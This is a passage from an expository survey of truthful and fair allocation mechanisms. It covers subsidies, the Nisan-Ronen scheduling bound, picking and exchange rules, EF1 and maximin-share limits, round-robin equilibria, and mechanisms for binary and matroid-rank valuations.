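However, it may leave unwanted goods unassigned. If the organiser must hand out everything, people can profit by hiding what they want. Suppose there are six goods, and Ann and Ben both claim to want only the first two. Each gets one of these, and one of them, say Ann, gets at least two of the other four. If she secretly wants two of those as well, her bundle is worth 3 dollars to her. If she had been honest, the most equal allocation would have given Ben the first two goods and her only the other two that she wants. The organiser would have to pay her at least a dollar to make up the difference. By the same argument, the subsidy must be at least k dollars when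 there are 6k goods, so it grows with the number of goods.

For arbitrary additive valuations, Goko and colleagues turn the second-price auctions into a subsidy scheme. Each person gets m dollars in advance, one for every good, and pays for her purchases out of this sum, which always covers them. Everyone gets the same advance, so it affects neither envy nor incentives. The scheme also works if goods are worth more together than separately, as long as each person values all the goods together at no more than m dollars and the organiser uses general VCG payments.

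It can be expensive. In Ann and Ben's four-good example, suppose no good can be worth more than 10 to anyone. Each then gets 40 in advance, and after the auctions Ann keeps 39 and Ben keeps 26. The organiser has spent 65 to distribute goods worth 33 to their recipients. If the organiser knew the values, she could choose the same allocation and pay Ann 4, or give Ann goods a and b and pay nothing.

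Truthfulness explains only part of the high worst-case cost. Suppose one person values each of m goods at a dollar and the other values each at slightly less. Maximising welfare means giving the first person everything, and the other must then receive almost m dollars to be free of envy, even if both are known to be honest. Goko and colleagues leave open whether a truthful, envy-free mechanism that hands out every good could use less money if it didn't have to maximise welfare.

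### Sharing work when machines differ

Minimising the makespan is no longer monotone once every machine has its own private time for every job. Giving each job to the machine that does it fastest, with VCG payments, remains truthful, but the makespan can be nearly n times the optimum. Suppose one of n machines takes 60 minutes for each of n jobs and the others take 61. The fastest machine gets every job and works for n hours, although all the jobs could be finished in 61 minutes if each machine took one.

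Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic truthful mechanism has a better guarantee. Weak monotonicity makes this plausible. If a machine lowers its reported time for every job it gets and raises it for all the others, it must still get the same jobs, because every other set has become less attractive relative to the one it has.

Suppose two machines each get two of four jobs, and every job takes either machine an hour. Machine 1 then changes its report to almost no time for its own two jobs and slightly more than an hour for the others. A truthful mechanism must leave machine 1 with exactly the jobs it had, so machine 2 still works for two hours. If machine 1 could take over one of machine 2's jobs, both would finish in little more than an hour. Nisan and Ronen used this kind of argument to show that no truthful mechanism can guarantee a finishing time less than twice the shortest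 possible.

For many years researchers could raise this bound only slightly, to 2.41, 2.61, 2.75 and then 3. *On the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2020) proved a bound of 1 + √(n − 1), and *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* settled the question by raising the bound to n. The result holds even for mechanisms with unlimited computing time. An algorithm that doesn't have to be truthful can find the best schedule given unlimited time, or get within a factor of 2 in polynomial time.

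The proof relies on a central machine that shares one job with each of the n − 1 others, where each job would take the other machine about an hour. The central machine gets a job if it reports a time below a threshold set by the mechanism. For any mechanism with a guarantee of at most n, there is a case where these thresholds add up to nearly n − 1 hours or more, and the central machine still gets all the jobs when it reports times just below every threshold at once. It then works for about n − 1 hours on jobs that the others could finish in one. Adding a one-hour job that only the central machine can reasonably do raises the ratio to n.

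The limit depends on how much the machines' owners can lie about. If each job takes a machine either a fixed short time or a fixed long time, a deterministic truthful mechanism by Lavi and Swamy gets within a factor of 2 of the best schedule. Even in this case, no truthful mechanism can always find the best one.

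## Which truthful rules exist without money, and how fair can they be?

In the auctions described earlier, payments kept people from overstating their values. Without payments, everyone in the single-parameter setting wants the heaviest bundle possible. If one bid brought Ann a heavier bundle than another, she would submit that bid whatever her true value, so a truthful rule must give her the same weight for every bid.

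That weight may still depend on other people's bids. With three people, Carl's bid could determine which of two unequal bundles goes to Ann and which to Ben, as long as his own bundle stays the same. With two people and no leftover goods, both weights are fixed before anyone bids, because Ben's bid can't change Ann's weight without changing his own.

Without money, a truthful rule therefore cannot sort by valuation, but the organiser can still divide the goods into fair bundles and hand them out in alphabetical order by name. When people value the goods differently, she needs their reports to tell which allocations are fair, and using those reports may give people a reason to lie.

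### A menu fixed by the others

Suppose everyone except Ann has submitted a report. The bundles she could get by varying her report form her menu. Her report selects a bundle from the menu but cannot change the menu. A rule is truthful if and only if it always gives each person the bundle on her menu that is worth most according to her report. If Ann got anything less, she could submit the report that leads to the better bundle, and if she always gets the best one, no lie can improve on it. The menu is the price list from Myerson's lemma with every price set to zero.

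Round-robin doesn't always give people the best bundle on their menus. In the earlier four-good example, Ann values a, b, c and d at 10, 9, 4 and 1, and Ben values them at 1, 10, 9 and 4. If Ann picks first and Ben is honest, her menu contains every pair except {b, c}. If she reports honestly, she gets {a, c} instead of the best pair, {a, b}.

The organiser could try to fix this by always giving Ann the best pair on her menu. But Ben gets whatever Ann doesn't, and his bundle must also be the best on a menu that depends only on Ann's report. Few rules satisfy both requirements.

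### Picking and exchanging

In *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments*, Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2018) identified all the truthful rules for two people with additive valuations when the organiser hands out every good and doesn't randomise. These rules combine two simple procedures.

In a picking rule, the organiser divides the goods into two lists, one for Ann and one for Ben, before seeing any reports. She also fixes a set of offers for Ann, each made up of some of the goods on Ann's list. Ann gets the offer she values most, and Ben gets the rest of her list. Ben chooses from his own list in the same way, and Ann gets what remains. Suppose Ann may have either a or b, and Ben may have either c or d. With their usual values, Ann takes a and Ben takes c, so Ann gets {a, d}, worth 11, and Ben gets {b, c}, worth 19. An offer can also contain several goods, so the organiser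 could instead let Ann choose between a alone and both b and c.

In an exchange rule, each person starts with certain goods, and the organiser lists the allowed swaps. A swap goes ahead if both people gain. Suppose Ann starts with b and c, Ben starts with a and d, and the only listed swap is c for a. Ann prefers a to c and Ben prefers c to a, so they swap. Ann's value rises from 13 to 19 and Ben's from 5 to 13. A lie could only block a swap that would help the liar or allow one that would hurt the liar.

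No good may appear in more than one listed swap. Suppose the organiser also listed the swap of b for a. Either swap would benefit both people, but Ann would rather give up c, and Ben would rather receive b, so one of them would always have a reason to lie. If the organiser chose b for a, Ann could block it by claiming to value b more than a. If the organiser chose c for a, Ben could block it by claiming to value a more than c.

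The organiser can apply the two procedures side by side to different goods. For example, Ann picks a or b, and Ben gets the other. Separately, Ann starts with c and Ben starts with d, and they can swap. Ann takes a, which leaves b for Ben. She prefers c to d, so they don't swap, and each ends up with a bundle worth 14.

Amanatidis and colleagues prove that every truthful rule for two people has this form. Conversely, every rule of this form is truthful if it breaks ties sensibly. If the organiser always broke ties between Ann's offers to leave Ben with the least, Ben might gain by misreporting which leftovers he wanted.

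Requiring Pareto efficiency, which means that no other allocation is better for someone and worse for nobody, eliminates all but three kinds of these rules. In the first, one person gets everything. In the second, one person picks all the goods but one. In the third, one person starts with a single good and the other with all the rest, and they can swap everything they have. None of these is fair when there are many goods.

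### Who controls each good

The proof of the full characterisation is long, but its first step is short and already implies a limit on fairness. That step uses two definitions. A person strongly desires a set S if each good in S is worth more to her than all the goods outside S combined. She controls S if she gets all of it whenever she reports strongly desiring it, whatever the other person reports.

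The Control Lemma concerns a truthful rule for two people. Suppose there is a single pair of reports in which both people strongly desire S and Ann gets all of it. Then Ann controls S and every part of S. The proof changes one report at a time:

1. Let Ben submit any other report while Ann's stays the same. If this brought him even one good from S, he would have gained by submitting it when he strongly desired S, since one good from S was then worth more to him than everything outside it. So Ann still gets all of S.
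2. Now let Ann submit any other report in which she strongly desires S. If she missed a good in S, she would gain by returning to her first report, which brings her all of S. So she still gets all of it.
3. Finally, suppose Ann strongly desires only part of S. If she missed a good in that part, she would gain by claiming to strongly desire the whole of S. So she gets the part she desires.

Let S be a single good. The organiser hands out everything, so when both people strongly desire the good, one of them must get it. By the lemma, that person controls it. So exactly one person controls each good under a truthful rule.

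This prevents the organiser from responding when the other person needs a good far more. Suppose Ann controls a, and the two people have these values:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ann strongly desires a, so she gets it. Ben gets goods worth at most 3 to him, and he values her bundle at least 999,997 more than his own. If Ben got a and Ann got the rest, he would envy nobody, and she would value his bundle only 1 more than hers. Ben's envy under the truthful rule grows without limit as his value for a rises, so no truthful rule can keep envy within a fixed multiple of the lowest possible level, even if that multiple can depend on the number of goods.

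The same example rules out any approximation to the best possible proportionality. Giving item a to Ben would leave Ann with 3/7 of her total value and Ben with almost all of his. Under the truthful rule, Ben's fraction can be arbitrarily close to zero.

### EF1 stops at four goods

EF1 and the maximin share (MMS) are easier to satisfy. In the example above, Ben's envy disappears if we remove good a from Ann's bundle. If Ann gets only good a, Ben gets the other three goods, which are worth exactly his MMS of 3.

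Fairness fails again when one person controls two goods. Suppose Ann controls the pair {a, b} and strongly desires it, while Ben values each of the two at a million and every other good at 1. Ann gets both, so Ben still envies her after one good is removed from her bundle, and his own bundle is worth a negligible fraction of his MMS. A truthful rule that guarantees EF1 or any fixed fraction of the MMS for a given number of goods therefore cannot let anyone control a pair.

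This condition eliminates most picking and exchange rules. A person controls a pair if one of her offers contains two goods, if she starts with two goods, or if she starts with one and also picks another. With three or more goods, the only remaining kind of rule has the organiser divide the goods into two lists, one for each person. Each person gets her favourite good from her own list, and the other person gets the rest of that list. A list may contain one good or none.

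Dividing four goods into two lists of two, one for Ann and one for Ben, always leads to an EF1 allocation. Ben gets the good he picks from his own list and the one Ann leaves on hers. Ann values the good she left no more than the one she picked, so she does not envy Ben once the good from his list is removed. The same argument applies to Ben.

With five goods, one list must contain at least three. Suppose Ann picks from {a, b, c} and Ben picks from {d, e}.

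| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 9 |

Ann takes a and Ben takes d, so Ann gets {a, e}, worth 12 to her. Ben gets {b, c, d}, worth 30 to Ann, or 20 after any one good is removed, so the allocation is not EF1. If Ann's list contains four or all five of the goods, she gets one good and Ben gets four, which isn't EF1 if she values all the goods equally. If Ben has the longer list, the same failures occur with the roles reversed.

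Amanatidis and colleagues prove that with more than four goods, no truthful rule that divides all of them between two people can guarantee EF1. *When is Truthfully Allocating Chores no Harder than Goods?* (2025) shows that the limit for chores is also four.

### One good for Ann and the rest for Ben

When two people divide goods, no truthful rule has a better maximin share guarantee than letting Ann pick any one good and giving Ben the rest.

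Ben always gets his full MMS. However he splits the goods into two bundles, the good Ann took is in only one of them, so he has everything in the other. Ann may get much less of hers. If she splits m goods into two bundles, one contains at most ⌊m/2⌋ goods (m/2 rounded down). None of these is worth more than her favourite, so her favourite is worth at least 1/⌊m/2⌋ of her MMS. She gets exactly this fraction if she values all the goods equally. With 20 such goods, her MMS is the value of ten and she gets one.

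Dividing the goods between two lists doesn't improve the guarantee. Suppose Ann's list contains k goods, each worth about 1 to her. Ben's list contains one good she values at k, which Ben picks, and others she hardly values. Ann's MMS is about k, because she could put her whole list in one bundle and Ben's pick in the other, but she gets little more than 1. One of the two lists contains at least half the goods, so one player is guaranteed at most about 2/m of their MMS. Even the worst division guarantees 1/(m − 1) of the MMS.

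These rules use Ann's report only to find which good on her list she likes best, so a site such as Spliddit could not use its 1,000 points to make a truthful rule fairer. A rule that compared bundles of several goods would use the points, but it would also let someone control a pair.

Both limits are worst-case results for deterministic rules. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* (2026) notes that randomised rules can avoid them. *Truthful Fair Division under Stochastic Valuations* finds truthful rules that are very likely to be envy-free when values are random.

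### Three or more people

These impossibility results don't automatically extend to larger groups. With two people, any good the organiser withholds from Ann must go to Ben, but with three, the organiser could give it to Carl. An organiser who may throw goods away has similar freedom even with two people.

Babaioff and Manaker Morag (2024), in *On Truthful Mechanisms without Pareto-efficiency*, allow any number of people and leftover goods, but they require rules to be neutral and non-bossy. A rule is neutral if renaming the goods in every report renames them in the same way in the outcome. It is non-bossy if nobody can change another person's bundle without changing her own. The rule under which Carl's bid decides between Ann and Ben is bossy. With two people and no leftovers, every rule is non-bossy.

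When people are never indifferent between two bundles, the only truthful, neutral and non-bossy rules are serial-quota rules. The organiser fixes an order of people and a quota for each before seeing any reports. Each person in turn takes her favourite remaining goods, up to her quota. Honesty is best because she takes all her goods at once, whereas in round-robin she has to consider which goods will still be there at her next turn.

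Dropping any one of the three conditions allows other rules:

- Without truthfulness, the organiser could use round-robin, which is neutral and non-bossy.
- Without neutrality, she could ignore the reports and always give each person the same goods.
- Without non-bossiness, she could let the first person's report determine which goods everyone else gets as well.

Babaioff and Manaker Morag begin their proof with people who care above all about their favourite good, then about their second favourite, and so on. For these preferences, the three conditions imply Pareto efficiency when all goods are handed out. It then follows from earlier arguments by the economist John Hatfield that only serial-quota rules satisfy the conditions. A version of the Control Lemma extends the result to other classes of preferences, including additive valuations without ties. When some goods are left over, the proof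 treats them as the bundle of an additional person.

Serial-quota rules are unfair when there are many goods. Suppose five people share 1,000 goods, and the last to pick values only five of them, all equally. Her MMS is the value of one of those five. The first four people could take all five unless each has a quota of one good, so the organiser must set those quotas to guarantee the last person anything. If the organiser then hands out every good, the last person gets 996.

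The fourth person then has the weakest guarantee. Suppose she values three goods very highly and the other 997 at 1 each, and the first three people take the valuable ones. She gets a single good worth 1, but her MMS is 498, because she could put each of the three valuable goods in its own bundle and split the rest between the remaining two bundles. In general, the best guarantee for n people and m goods is 1/⌊(m − n + 2)/2⌋ of the MMS, provided that there are at least n + 2 goods.

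To satisfy EF1, the organiser would have to throw away almost all the goods. Nobody except the last person can have a quota above one, because someone later in the order might want the same two goods most. The last person can have two goods, because everyone before her prefers their own pick to either of them. She can't have three, because someone with one good might value all the goods equally. An EF1 rule of this kind can therefore hand out at most n + 1 goods, or six of the 1,000. *Who Picks First?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for rules that don't waste goods. No such rule is truthful, neutral, non-bossy and EF1 if at least two people get more than one good each.

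Neutrality excludes some useful rules, even though EF1 and the MMS don't depend on what the goods are called. The two-list rule for four goods is truthful and EF1, but it isn't neutral, because Ann can pick good a but not good c. A neutral and truthful EF1 rule for two people can hand out at most three goods. The theorem therefore doesn't show that truthfulness alone prevents fairness in larger groups.

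Amanatidis and colleagues describe many other truthful rules for three or more people. For example, after Ann picks from her list, the others can share the rest of it under another truthful rule, which the organiser can choose based on what Ann left. Three people can also take part in a single swap. This family doesn't contain every truthful rule. Babaioff and Manaker Morag leave open how fair a rule can be without neutrality or without non-bossiness.

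*On the Limitations of Truthful Maximin Share Approximation* (2026) requires neither condition. It proves that truthful rules, including randomised ones, can't match the maximin share guarantees available when the organiser knows people's values, at least for groups of two, three or sufficiently many people.

### Fair outcomes from dishonest reports

An organiser who wants a fair outcome may not care whether people are honest, so in 2021 Amanatidis and colleagues asked whether a rule that isn't truthful could still be fair by people's true values. They studied pure Nash equilibria, in which everyone submits a definite report and nobody could gain by changing only their own report.

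In the four-good example, such an equilibrium arises when Ann falsely ranks b above a and Ben is honest. She gets her favourite pair, so she can't do better. Ben gets {c, d}, worth 13, and the only other pair he could get is {a, d}, worth 5.

With two people, every pure equilibrium of round-robin is EF1 by their true values. The person who picks first could secure at least half of her total value by being honest, whatever the other person reports. In equilibrium she gets at least that much, so she has no envy. The person who picks second can't influence the first pick, but he picks first among the remaining goods and could secure at least half of their value by being honest. In equilibrium he gets at least that much, so removing the first pick from her bundle eliminates his envy.

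The 2021 paper extended this claim to any number of people, but its proof contained an error. In 2026, Amanatidis and colleagues published a correction with a counterexample. Ann, Ben and Carl pick in that order until eight goods are gone. Their values for each good are as follows:

| | a, b, c | x, y, z | p, q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Carl | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ann ranks a, b and c first, followed by x, y and z. Ben ranks x, y and z first. Carl ranks p first, followed by x, y and q. Ann gets {a, b, c}, Ben gets {x, y, z} and Carl gets {p, q}. Ann and Carl can't gain by changing their reports, because Ann always gets three goods, Carl always gets two, and both value all goods equally.

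Ben's bundle is worth 15 to him. He could get b or c instead of one of his goods, but Ann and Carl would then take two of x, y and z. He would end up with at most 8 + 5 + 2 = 15, so he can't gain either. But he values Ann's bundle at 24, and still at 16 after one good is removed, so the equilibrium is not EF1.

Ben would have done just as well by reporting honestly. He would get {b, x, q}, also worth 15, while Ann would get {a, c, z}. He would value her bundle at 21, or 13 without one of its best goods, so the allocation would be EF1 from his point of view. An equilibrium requires only that Ben can't get a better bundle for himself, whatever his report gives Ann.

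The correction also proves two weaker guarantees for every pure equilibrium of round-robin. Each person values her own bundle at least half as much as anyone else's with some good removed. She would also reach her proportional share, 1/n of her total value, by adding at most one good from someone else's bundle.

The guarantee of one half might be improved, but not beyond two thirds. Amanatidis and colleagues construct equilibria in which one person holds k goods that she values at 2 each and envies someone with k goods that she values at 3 each. Whenever she takes two of those goods, she loses at least three of her own because of the others' reports. As k grows, the value of her bundle approaches two thirds of her value for the other person's bundle with one good removed.

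For two people, a version of cut-and-choose has better equilibria than round-robin. The organiser splits the goods into two bundles according to Ann's report, and Ben gets the bundle he prefers. A fast algorithm makes the split, so honest reports can leave someone with only about 5/6 of their MMS. The 2021 paper proves that this rule always has pure equilibria, and that all of them give both people their full MMS, a stronger guarantee than honest reports provide.

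If a rule guarantees honest people a fraction of their maximin share (MMS), everyone gets at least that fraction in any equilibrium, since anyone getting less could do better by reporting honestly. But this is useful only if the rule has equilibria. According to *Round-Robin Beyond Additive Agents*, round-robin was the only fair rule for more than two people that researchers had proved to have equilibria.

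### Getting to an equilibrium

These guarantees assume that people reach an equilibrium, and the 2021 paper doesn't study how they would. Finding a best report, like finding a profitable lie in round-robin, requires predicting the others' reports and can be computationally hard. Under the cut-and-choose rule, it is NP-hard even with two people.

People who know each other's values may still fail to coordinate, because there can be several equilibria. Round-robin always has one, called the bluff profile, that produces the same allocation as honest reports and is therefore EF1. In it, everyone reports the same ranking, which lists the goods in the order honest people would have picked them. In Ann and Ben's example, both report the ranking a, b, c, d. Ben hardly wants a, but he ranks it first so that Ann can't leave it for later. Each gets a bundle worth 14.

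Ann would prefer the other equilibrium, in which she ranks b first and gets 19. If she submits that report while Ben bluffs, she gets {b, c}, worth 13 to her, and he gets {a, d}, worth 5 to him. He values her bundle at 19, or 9 without b, so the allocation isn't EF1. Their reports come from different equilibria, and both do worse than they would in either one.

Small mistakes in reporting harm fairness less. *Round-Robin Beyond Additive Agents* proves that if everyone gets at least a fraction α of what their best report would bring, each person values their own bundle at no less than α/2 of anyone else's after one good is removed from the other bundle. If everyone comes within 10% of their best result, the guarantee is 45%. Ben's bluff was a much larger mistake, because he got 5 when an honest report would have brought him 13.

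A person who can't predict what the others will report has good reason to be honest in round-robin, because honesty guarantees her EF1, which she might not get in an equilibrium. Psomas and Verma showed that round-robin is also "not obviously manipulable", meaning that a lie can't improve either the best or the worst result she might get across all the reports the others could submit.

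## For which preferences does the conflict disappear?

The worst cases for truthful rules without money involve someone who values one or two goods a million times more than the rest. Such cases can't arise under binary valuations, where every good is worth 1 to the people who want it and 0 to everyone else. A bundle's value to a person is then the number of goods in it that she wants, and her report is a list of the goods she wants. *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2020) compares this setting to approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they accept. It also gives a deterministic rule for binary valuations that is truthful, EF1 and Pareto efficient for any number of people and goods.

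The organiser sets aside the goods that nobody wants and divides the rest to maximise Nash welfare. If she can't give everyone something they want, she first maximises the number of people who do get something they want, and then the product of their values. She also fixes an order of people in advance. If several allocations tie, she picks the one that gives the first person the most, then the second, and so on.

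### Carl hides a good

Suppose the order is Ann, Ben, Carl, and they want these goods:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Carl | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only Ann wants a and b, and only Carl wants e, so Ann gets a and b and Carl gets e. If Ben gets both c and d, the values are 2, 2 and 1, with a product of 4. If Ben gets c and Carl gets d, the values are 2, 1 and 2, and the product is again 4. No other allocation has a product above 3. Ben comes before Carl, so he gets c and d, and Carl gets only e.

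Carl might hide that he wants e, so that he seems to have nothing. The organiser then gives him d and leaves Ben with c. But nobody claims e any more, so she sets it aside, and Carl has only swapped e for d. Claiming unwanted goods doesn't help either. If Ben also claimed e, the organiser might give him c and e and give Carl d, leaving Ben with one good he wants instead of two.

Carl cannot get both d and e by lying. The organiser gives people only goods they claim, so he would have to claim both. If he received both, Ben would have at most c. Moving d from Carl to Ben would then either improve the allocation by the organiser's measure or produce a tie, which she would break in Ben's favour.

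Sometimes such a transfer has to run through a chain, in which one person takes a good from a second, who takes one from a third. Halpern and colleagues prove that a Pareto-efficient allocation maximises Nash welfare exactly when nobody can take a good, directly or through a chain, from a person who has at least two more. They use this to show that the rule is group strategy-proof, meaning that no group can lie so that every member gains. The proof starts with the group member who has the fewest goods when everyone is honest. The set made up of her, everyone with fewer goods, and everyone they can take from through chains already holds all the goods that any of its members wants. Each person in this set has at most one more good than she does. If all the liars gained, some honest person in this set would lose a good while a chain still connected him to a liar. Passing goods back along that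 chain would give an allocation that ranks higher under the rule.

The other properties are easier to prove. Every good that somebody wants goes to someone who wants it, so the allocation is Pareto efficient and social welfare is as high as possible. For EF1, suppose Carl has x goods he wants and would still envy Ben if any one good were removed from Ben's bundle. Then Ben has y ≥ x + 2 goods. Giving Carl one that he wants changes the product of their values from xy to (x + 1)(y − 1), which is larger by y − x − 1, so the original allocation did not maximise Nash welfare.

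EF1 also gives everyone their MMS here. If Carl has x of the goods he wants, each of the other n − 1 people has at most x + 1 of them. He therefore wants at most nx + n − 1 goods, too few to fill n bundles with x + 1 each.

### The goods nobody claims

Setting goods aside is essential to the rule. If the organiser had given the unclaimed e to Carl, his lie would have brought him two goods. Halpern and colleagues prove that a rule cannot be truthful if it always maximises Nash welfare and hands out every good, even with two people and six goods.

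Other rules may do better. A computer search by Halpern and colleagues found a truthful, EF1 and Pareto-efficient rule that hands out all six goods to two people with binary valuations. With general additive valuations, truthful EF1 rules can hand out everything only when there are at most four goods, so binary valuations help even when the organiser can't set anything aside. The search did not finish in a reasonable time for seven goods, and the question remained open. *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations* (Babaioff, Ezra and Feige, 2020) proves that no deterministic truthful rule can hand out everything, maximise social welfare and satisfy EFX, which is stronger than EF1, even for two people with binary valuations.

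### Which conditions single out the rule

A rule can be EF1 and Pareto efficient without maximising Nash welfare. *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* (Brandl, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) gives an example in which Ann wants a, b, c and d, and Ben wants c, d, e, f, g and h. Maximising Nash welfare gives each of them four goods. But if Ann gets only a and b and Ben gets the other six, neither envies the other and every good goes to someone who wants it.

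Brandl and colleagues prove that, for any number of people, every rule that meets five conditions maximises Nash welfare. The rule must be EF1, truthful and neutral, which here means only that relabelling the goods leaves everyone's value unchanged. It must also hand out exactly the goods that somebody wants, and keep the allocation the same if someone stops claiming a good she wasn't getting. The last two conditions together imply Pareto efficiency.

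Suppose that, in the example, a rule that meets the conditions gave Ann only a and b. If she dropped her claim to d, she would still get only a and b, so someone who wants a, b and c gets two goods. By neutrality, the same is true of someone who wants a, b and any other single good from Ben's list.

Now suppose Ann wants a, b and two goods from Ben's list, say c and e. If she got c, then she could gain by also claiming e when she wants only a, b and c, and the same holds with c and e swapped. So she still gets only a and b. By the same argument, she gets only a and b when she wants three goods from Ben's list, and then when she wants four. In that last case Ben holds four goods that she wants while she has two, which violates EF1.

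Each condition is necessary. For two people, Brandl and colleagues describe rules that meet any four of the conditions but don't always maximise Nash welfare:

| Condition dropped | How the rule departs from maximum Nash welfare |
|---|---|
| EF1 | Ann gets everything she wants, and Ben gets whatever else he wants. |
| Truthfulness | If somebody wants each of five goods, Ann claims at least four and Ben claims two, Ann gets four and Ben gets one. |
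| Neutrality | If Ann wants both of two goods, she gets both when Ben wants only the second, but one when he wants only the first. |
| Handing out exactly the wanted goods | If there is only one good, nobody gets it. |
| Ignoring dropped claims | If there is only one good and only Ann wants it, Ben gets it. |

All but the first of these rules differ from maximum Nash welfare only in contrived cases. They show that the theorem needs each condition, but few organisers would consider using them.

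For two people, Brandl and colleagues also replace the condition about dropped claims with two others: nobody gets a good she doesn't want, and adding a good never makes anyone worse off. The case for the second condition is weaker, because their example of a rule that violates it still maximises Nash welfare and only breaks ties inconsistently.

The theorem covers egalitarian aims as well as Nash welfare. With binary valuations, the allocations that maximise Nash welfare are also leximin, meaning that they maximise the smallest value, then the second smallest, and so on. In the single-parameter setting, no payments could make the egalitarian rule truthful, because it gave more units to people who claimed to value each unit less. With binary valuations nobody can make that claim, and the egalitarian aim is compatible with truthfulness even without payments.

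### When a third shift adds nothing

Binary valuations assume that a person who wants a good can use it whatever else she has. Babaioff, Ezra and Feige (2021), in *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations*, give the example of art students who want to work as many shifts as possible as museum guides. If a student can work only two shifts a week, a third shift that week adds nothing. The paper allows matroid-rank valuations, in which each extra good adds 0 or 1 and returns diminish. Goko and colleagues allowed the same valuations for subsidies.

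Their mechanism compares allocations by Lorenz domination. One allocation Lorenz-dominates another if, for every k, its k lowest values add up to at least as much as the other's k lowest values. In the example with Carl, the values 1, 2 and 2 dominate 1, 1 and 3, because the two lowest add up to 3 instead of 2, while the lowest value and the total are the same. For general valuations, an allocation that dominates all others may not exist. For example, neither of the allocations with values 2 and 2 or 1 and 9 dominates the other, because the first has a higher lowest value but a lower total.

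With matroid-rank valuations, a Lorenz-dominating allocation always exists. Babaioff and colleagues prove this by considering the highest social welfare a group could reach if it had all the goods to itself. They show that a new member never adds more to this maximum in a larger group than in a smaller one. A theorem by the economists Dutta and Ray then implies that a dominating allocation exists.

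The prioritized egalitarian mechanism picks a Lorenz-dominating allocation in which nobody holds a useless good, and breaks ties by a fixed order of people. For binary valuations, it is the same as the rule of Halpern and colleagues. Taking k = 1 in the definition of Lorenz dominance shows that the allocation maximises the smallest value, and taking k = n shows that it maximises social welfare. The allocation also maximises Nash welfare, is EFX, and guarantees everyone at least half of their MMS.

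Careless tie-breaking would give people a reason to lie. In an example by Babaioff and colleagues, three people all want both of two goods, and the organiser breaks ties in favour of people who claim to want only one. Carl, who is last in the order, gets nothing if everyone is honest but gets a good if he claims to want only one.

With a fixed order, the proof of truthfulness changes a lie into the truth one step at a time. Suppose Carl gets some bundle by lying.

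1. He restricts his false report to the goods in that bundle. He still gets all of them.
2. He restricts it further to a largest set of goods in the bundle that are all useful to him together. He gets exactly this set.
3. He replaces the false report with his true valuation, restricted to the same set. Nothing changes, because both reports say that each good in the set adds 1.
4. He reveals his true valuation for all the other goods. His value can't fall.

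He therefore gets at least as much by telling the truth as by telling the lie. Most of the proof consists of showing that the mechanism behaves as the first, second and fourth steps require.

Barman and Verma (2021), in *Truthful and Fair Mechanisms for Matroid-Rank Valuations*, turn a similar idea into an exact test for truthfulness, which serves the same purpose as monotonicity in Myerson's lemma. A rule that gives nobody useless goods is truthful if and only if it meets two conditions. If a person removes one good from her report, the number of goods she gets must stay the same or fall by one. If she removes only goods she wasn't getting, the number must stay the same.

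Barman and Verma also prove that the prioritized egalitarian mechanism is group strategy-proof. Their result doesn't rule out collusion in which some members of a group gain and the others lose nothing. No Pareto-efficient rule can prevent such collusion for matroid-rank valuations.

### EF1 survives, but the full MMS does not

Suppose Ann wants only a and b, while Ben can use at most one of a and b and at most two of c, d, e and f. Ben could split the six goods into two bundles worth 3 each to him, so his MMS is 3. Ann's is 1. If Ann got a and Ben got b, c and d, both would get their MMS. But the values 2 and 2 Lorenz-dominate 1 and 3, so the mechanism gives Ann a and b and gives Ben two of the other goods. Ben doesn't envy Ann, but he gets only two thirds of his MMS.

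*Existence and Computation of Maximin Fair Allocations Under Matroid-Rank Valuations* (2020) proves that some allocation always gives everyone their full MMS under these valuations. The difficulty is to find one truthfully. Barman and Verma prove that no deterministic rule can be truthful, Pareto efficient and neutral in the weak sense above while always giving everyone their MMS. Their proof begins with the case of Ann and Ben:

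1. The rule must give Ann one of a and b, and give Ben the other and two more goods. Say Ann gets a and Ben gets b, c and d.
2. Suppose Ben wants only b, c and d. He must still get all three, or he would gain by submitting his earlier report. Ann still gets only a.
3. By neutrality, Ann also gets only one good if she wants a and c, or a and d, instead of a and b.
4. If Ann claims a, b, c and d, her MMS is 2. She must get a, which only she wants, and at least one of b, c and d.
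5. If a and that other good are the only two she really wants, she gets two goods by claiming all four and one by being honest.

The result still holds if we replace Pareto efficiency with a weaker condition, that the organiser leaves no good unassigned if someone could use it. The result doesn't rule out a mechanism that treats goods differently according to their labels.

Babaioff and colleagues also use an example to prove that, without diminishing returns, even a randomised truthful rule can't always maximise social welfare. Suppose Ann and Ben both want only b, c and d, and a rule that maximises social welfare gives Ann at least two of them. Now suppose Ann could also use good a, but not together with the others. Good d adds nothing if she has only a, but it adds 1 if she has a and c, so her valuation no longer has diminishing returns. Social welfare is now highest when she gets a and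 Ben gets the other three, so she would do better to hide her interest in a and get at least two of the others.

### Goods that people want more or less

If each good can have one of two values, such as 1 and 2, maximising Nash welfare still produces an EFX allocation, as Amanatidis and colleagues proved, but it is no longer truthful. Suppose Ben values three goods at 2 each, and Ann values a at 2 and b and c at 1 each. If both are honest, Ann gets a and Ben gets b and c, for a product of 2 × 4 = 8. If Ann claims that b is also worth 2, giving her a and b also gives a product of 4 × 2 = 8. Ann wins the tie because she comes first in the order, so she gets a bundle worth 3 to her instead of 2.

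The third step of the truthfulness proof fails here. With matroid-rank valuations, a liar's false report and true valuation must assign the same value to the useful goods she receives, but Ann's reports assign different values to b, although b is useful to her in both. According to Halpern and colleagues, Pareto efficiency and truthfulness conflict as severely with three possible values as they do with general additive valuations.

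Even a slight preference between wanted goods can make lying worthwhile. Suppose d is worth 1.01 to Carl and e is worth 1. If the organiser treats both as worth 1, Carl gets e if he is honest and d if he hides that he wants e. By lying he gains 0.01, Ben loses a good, and nobody gets e.

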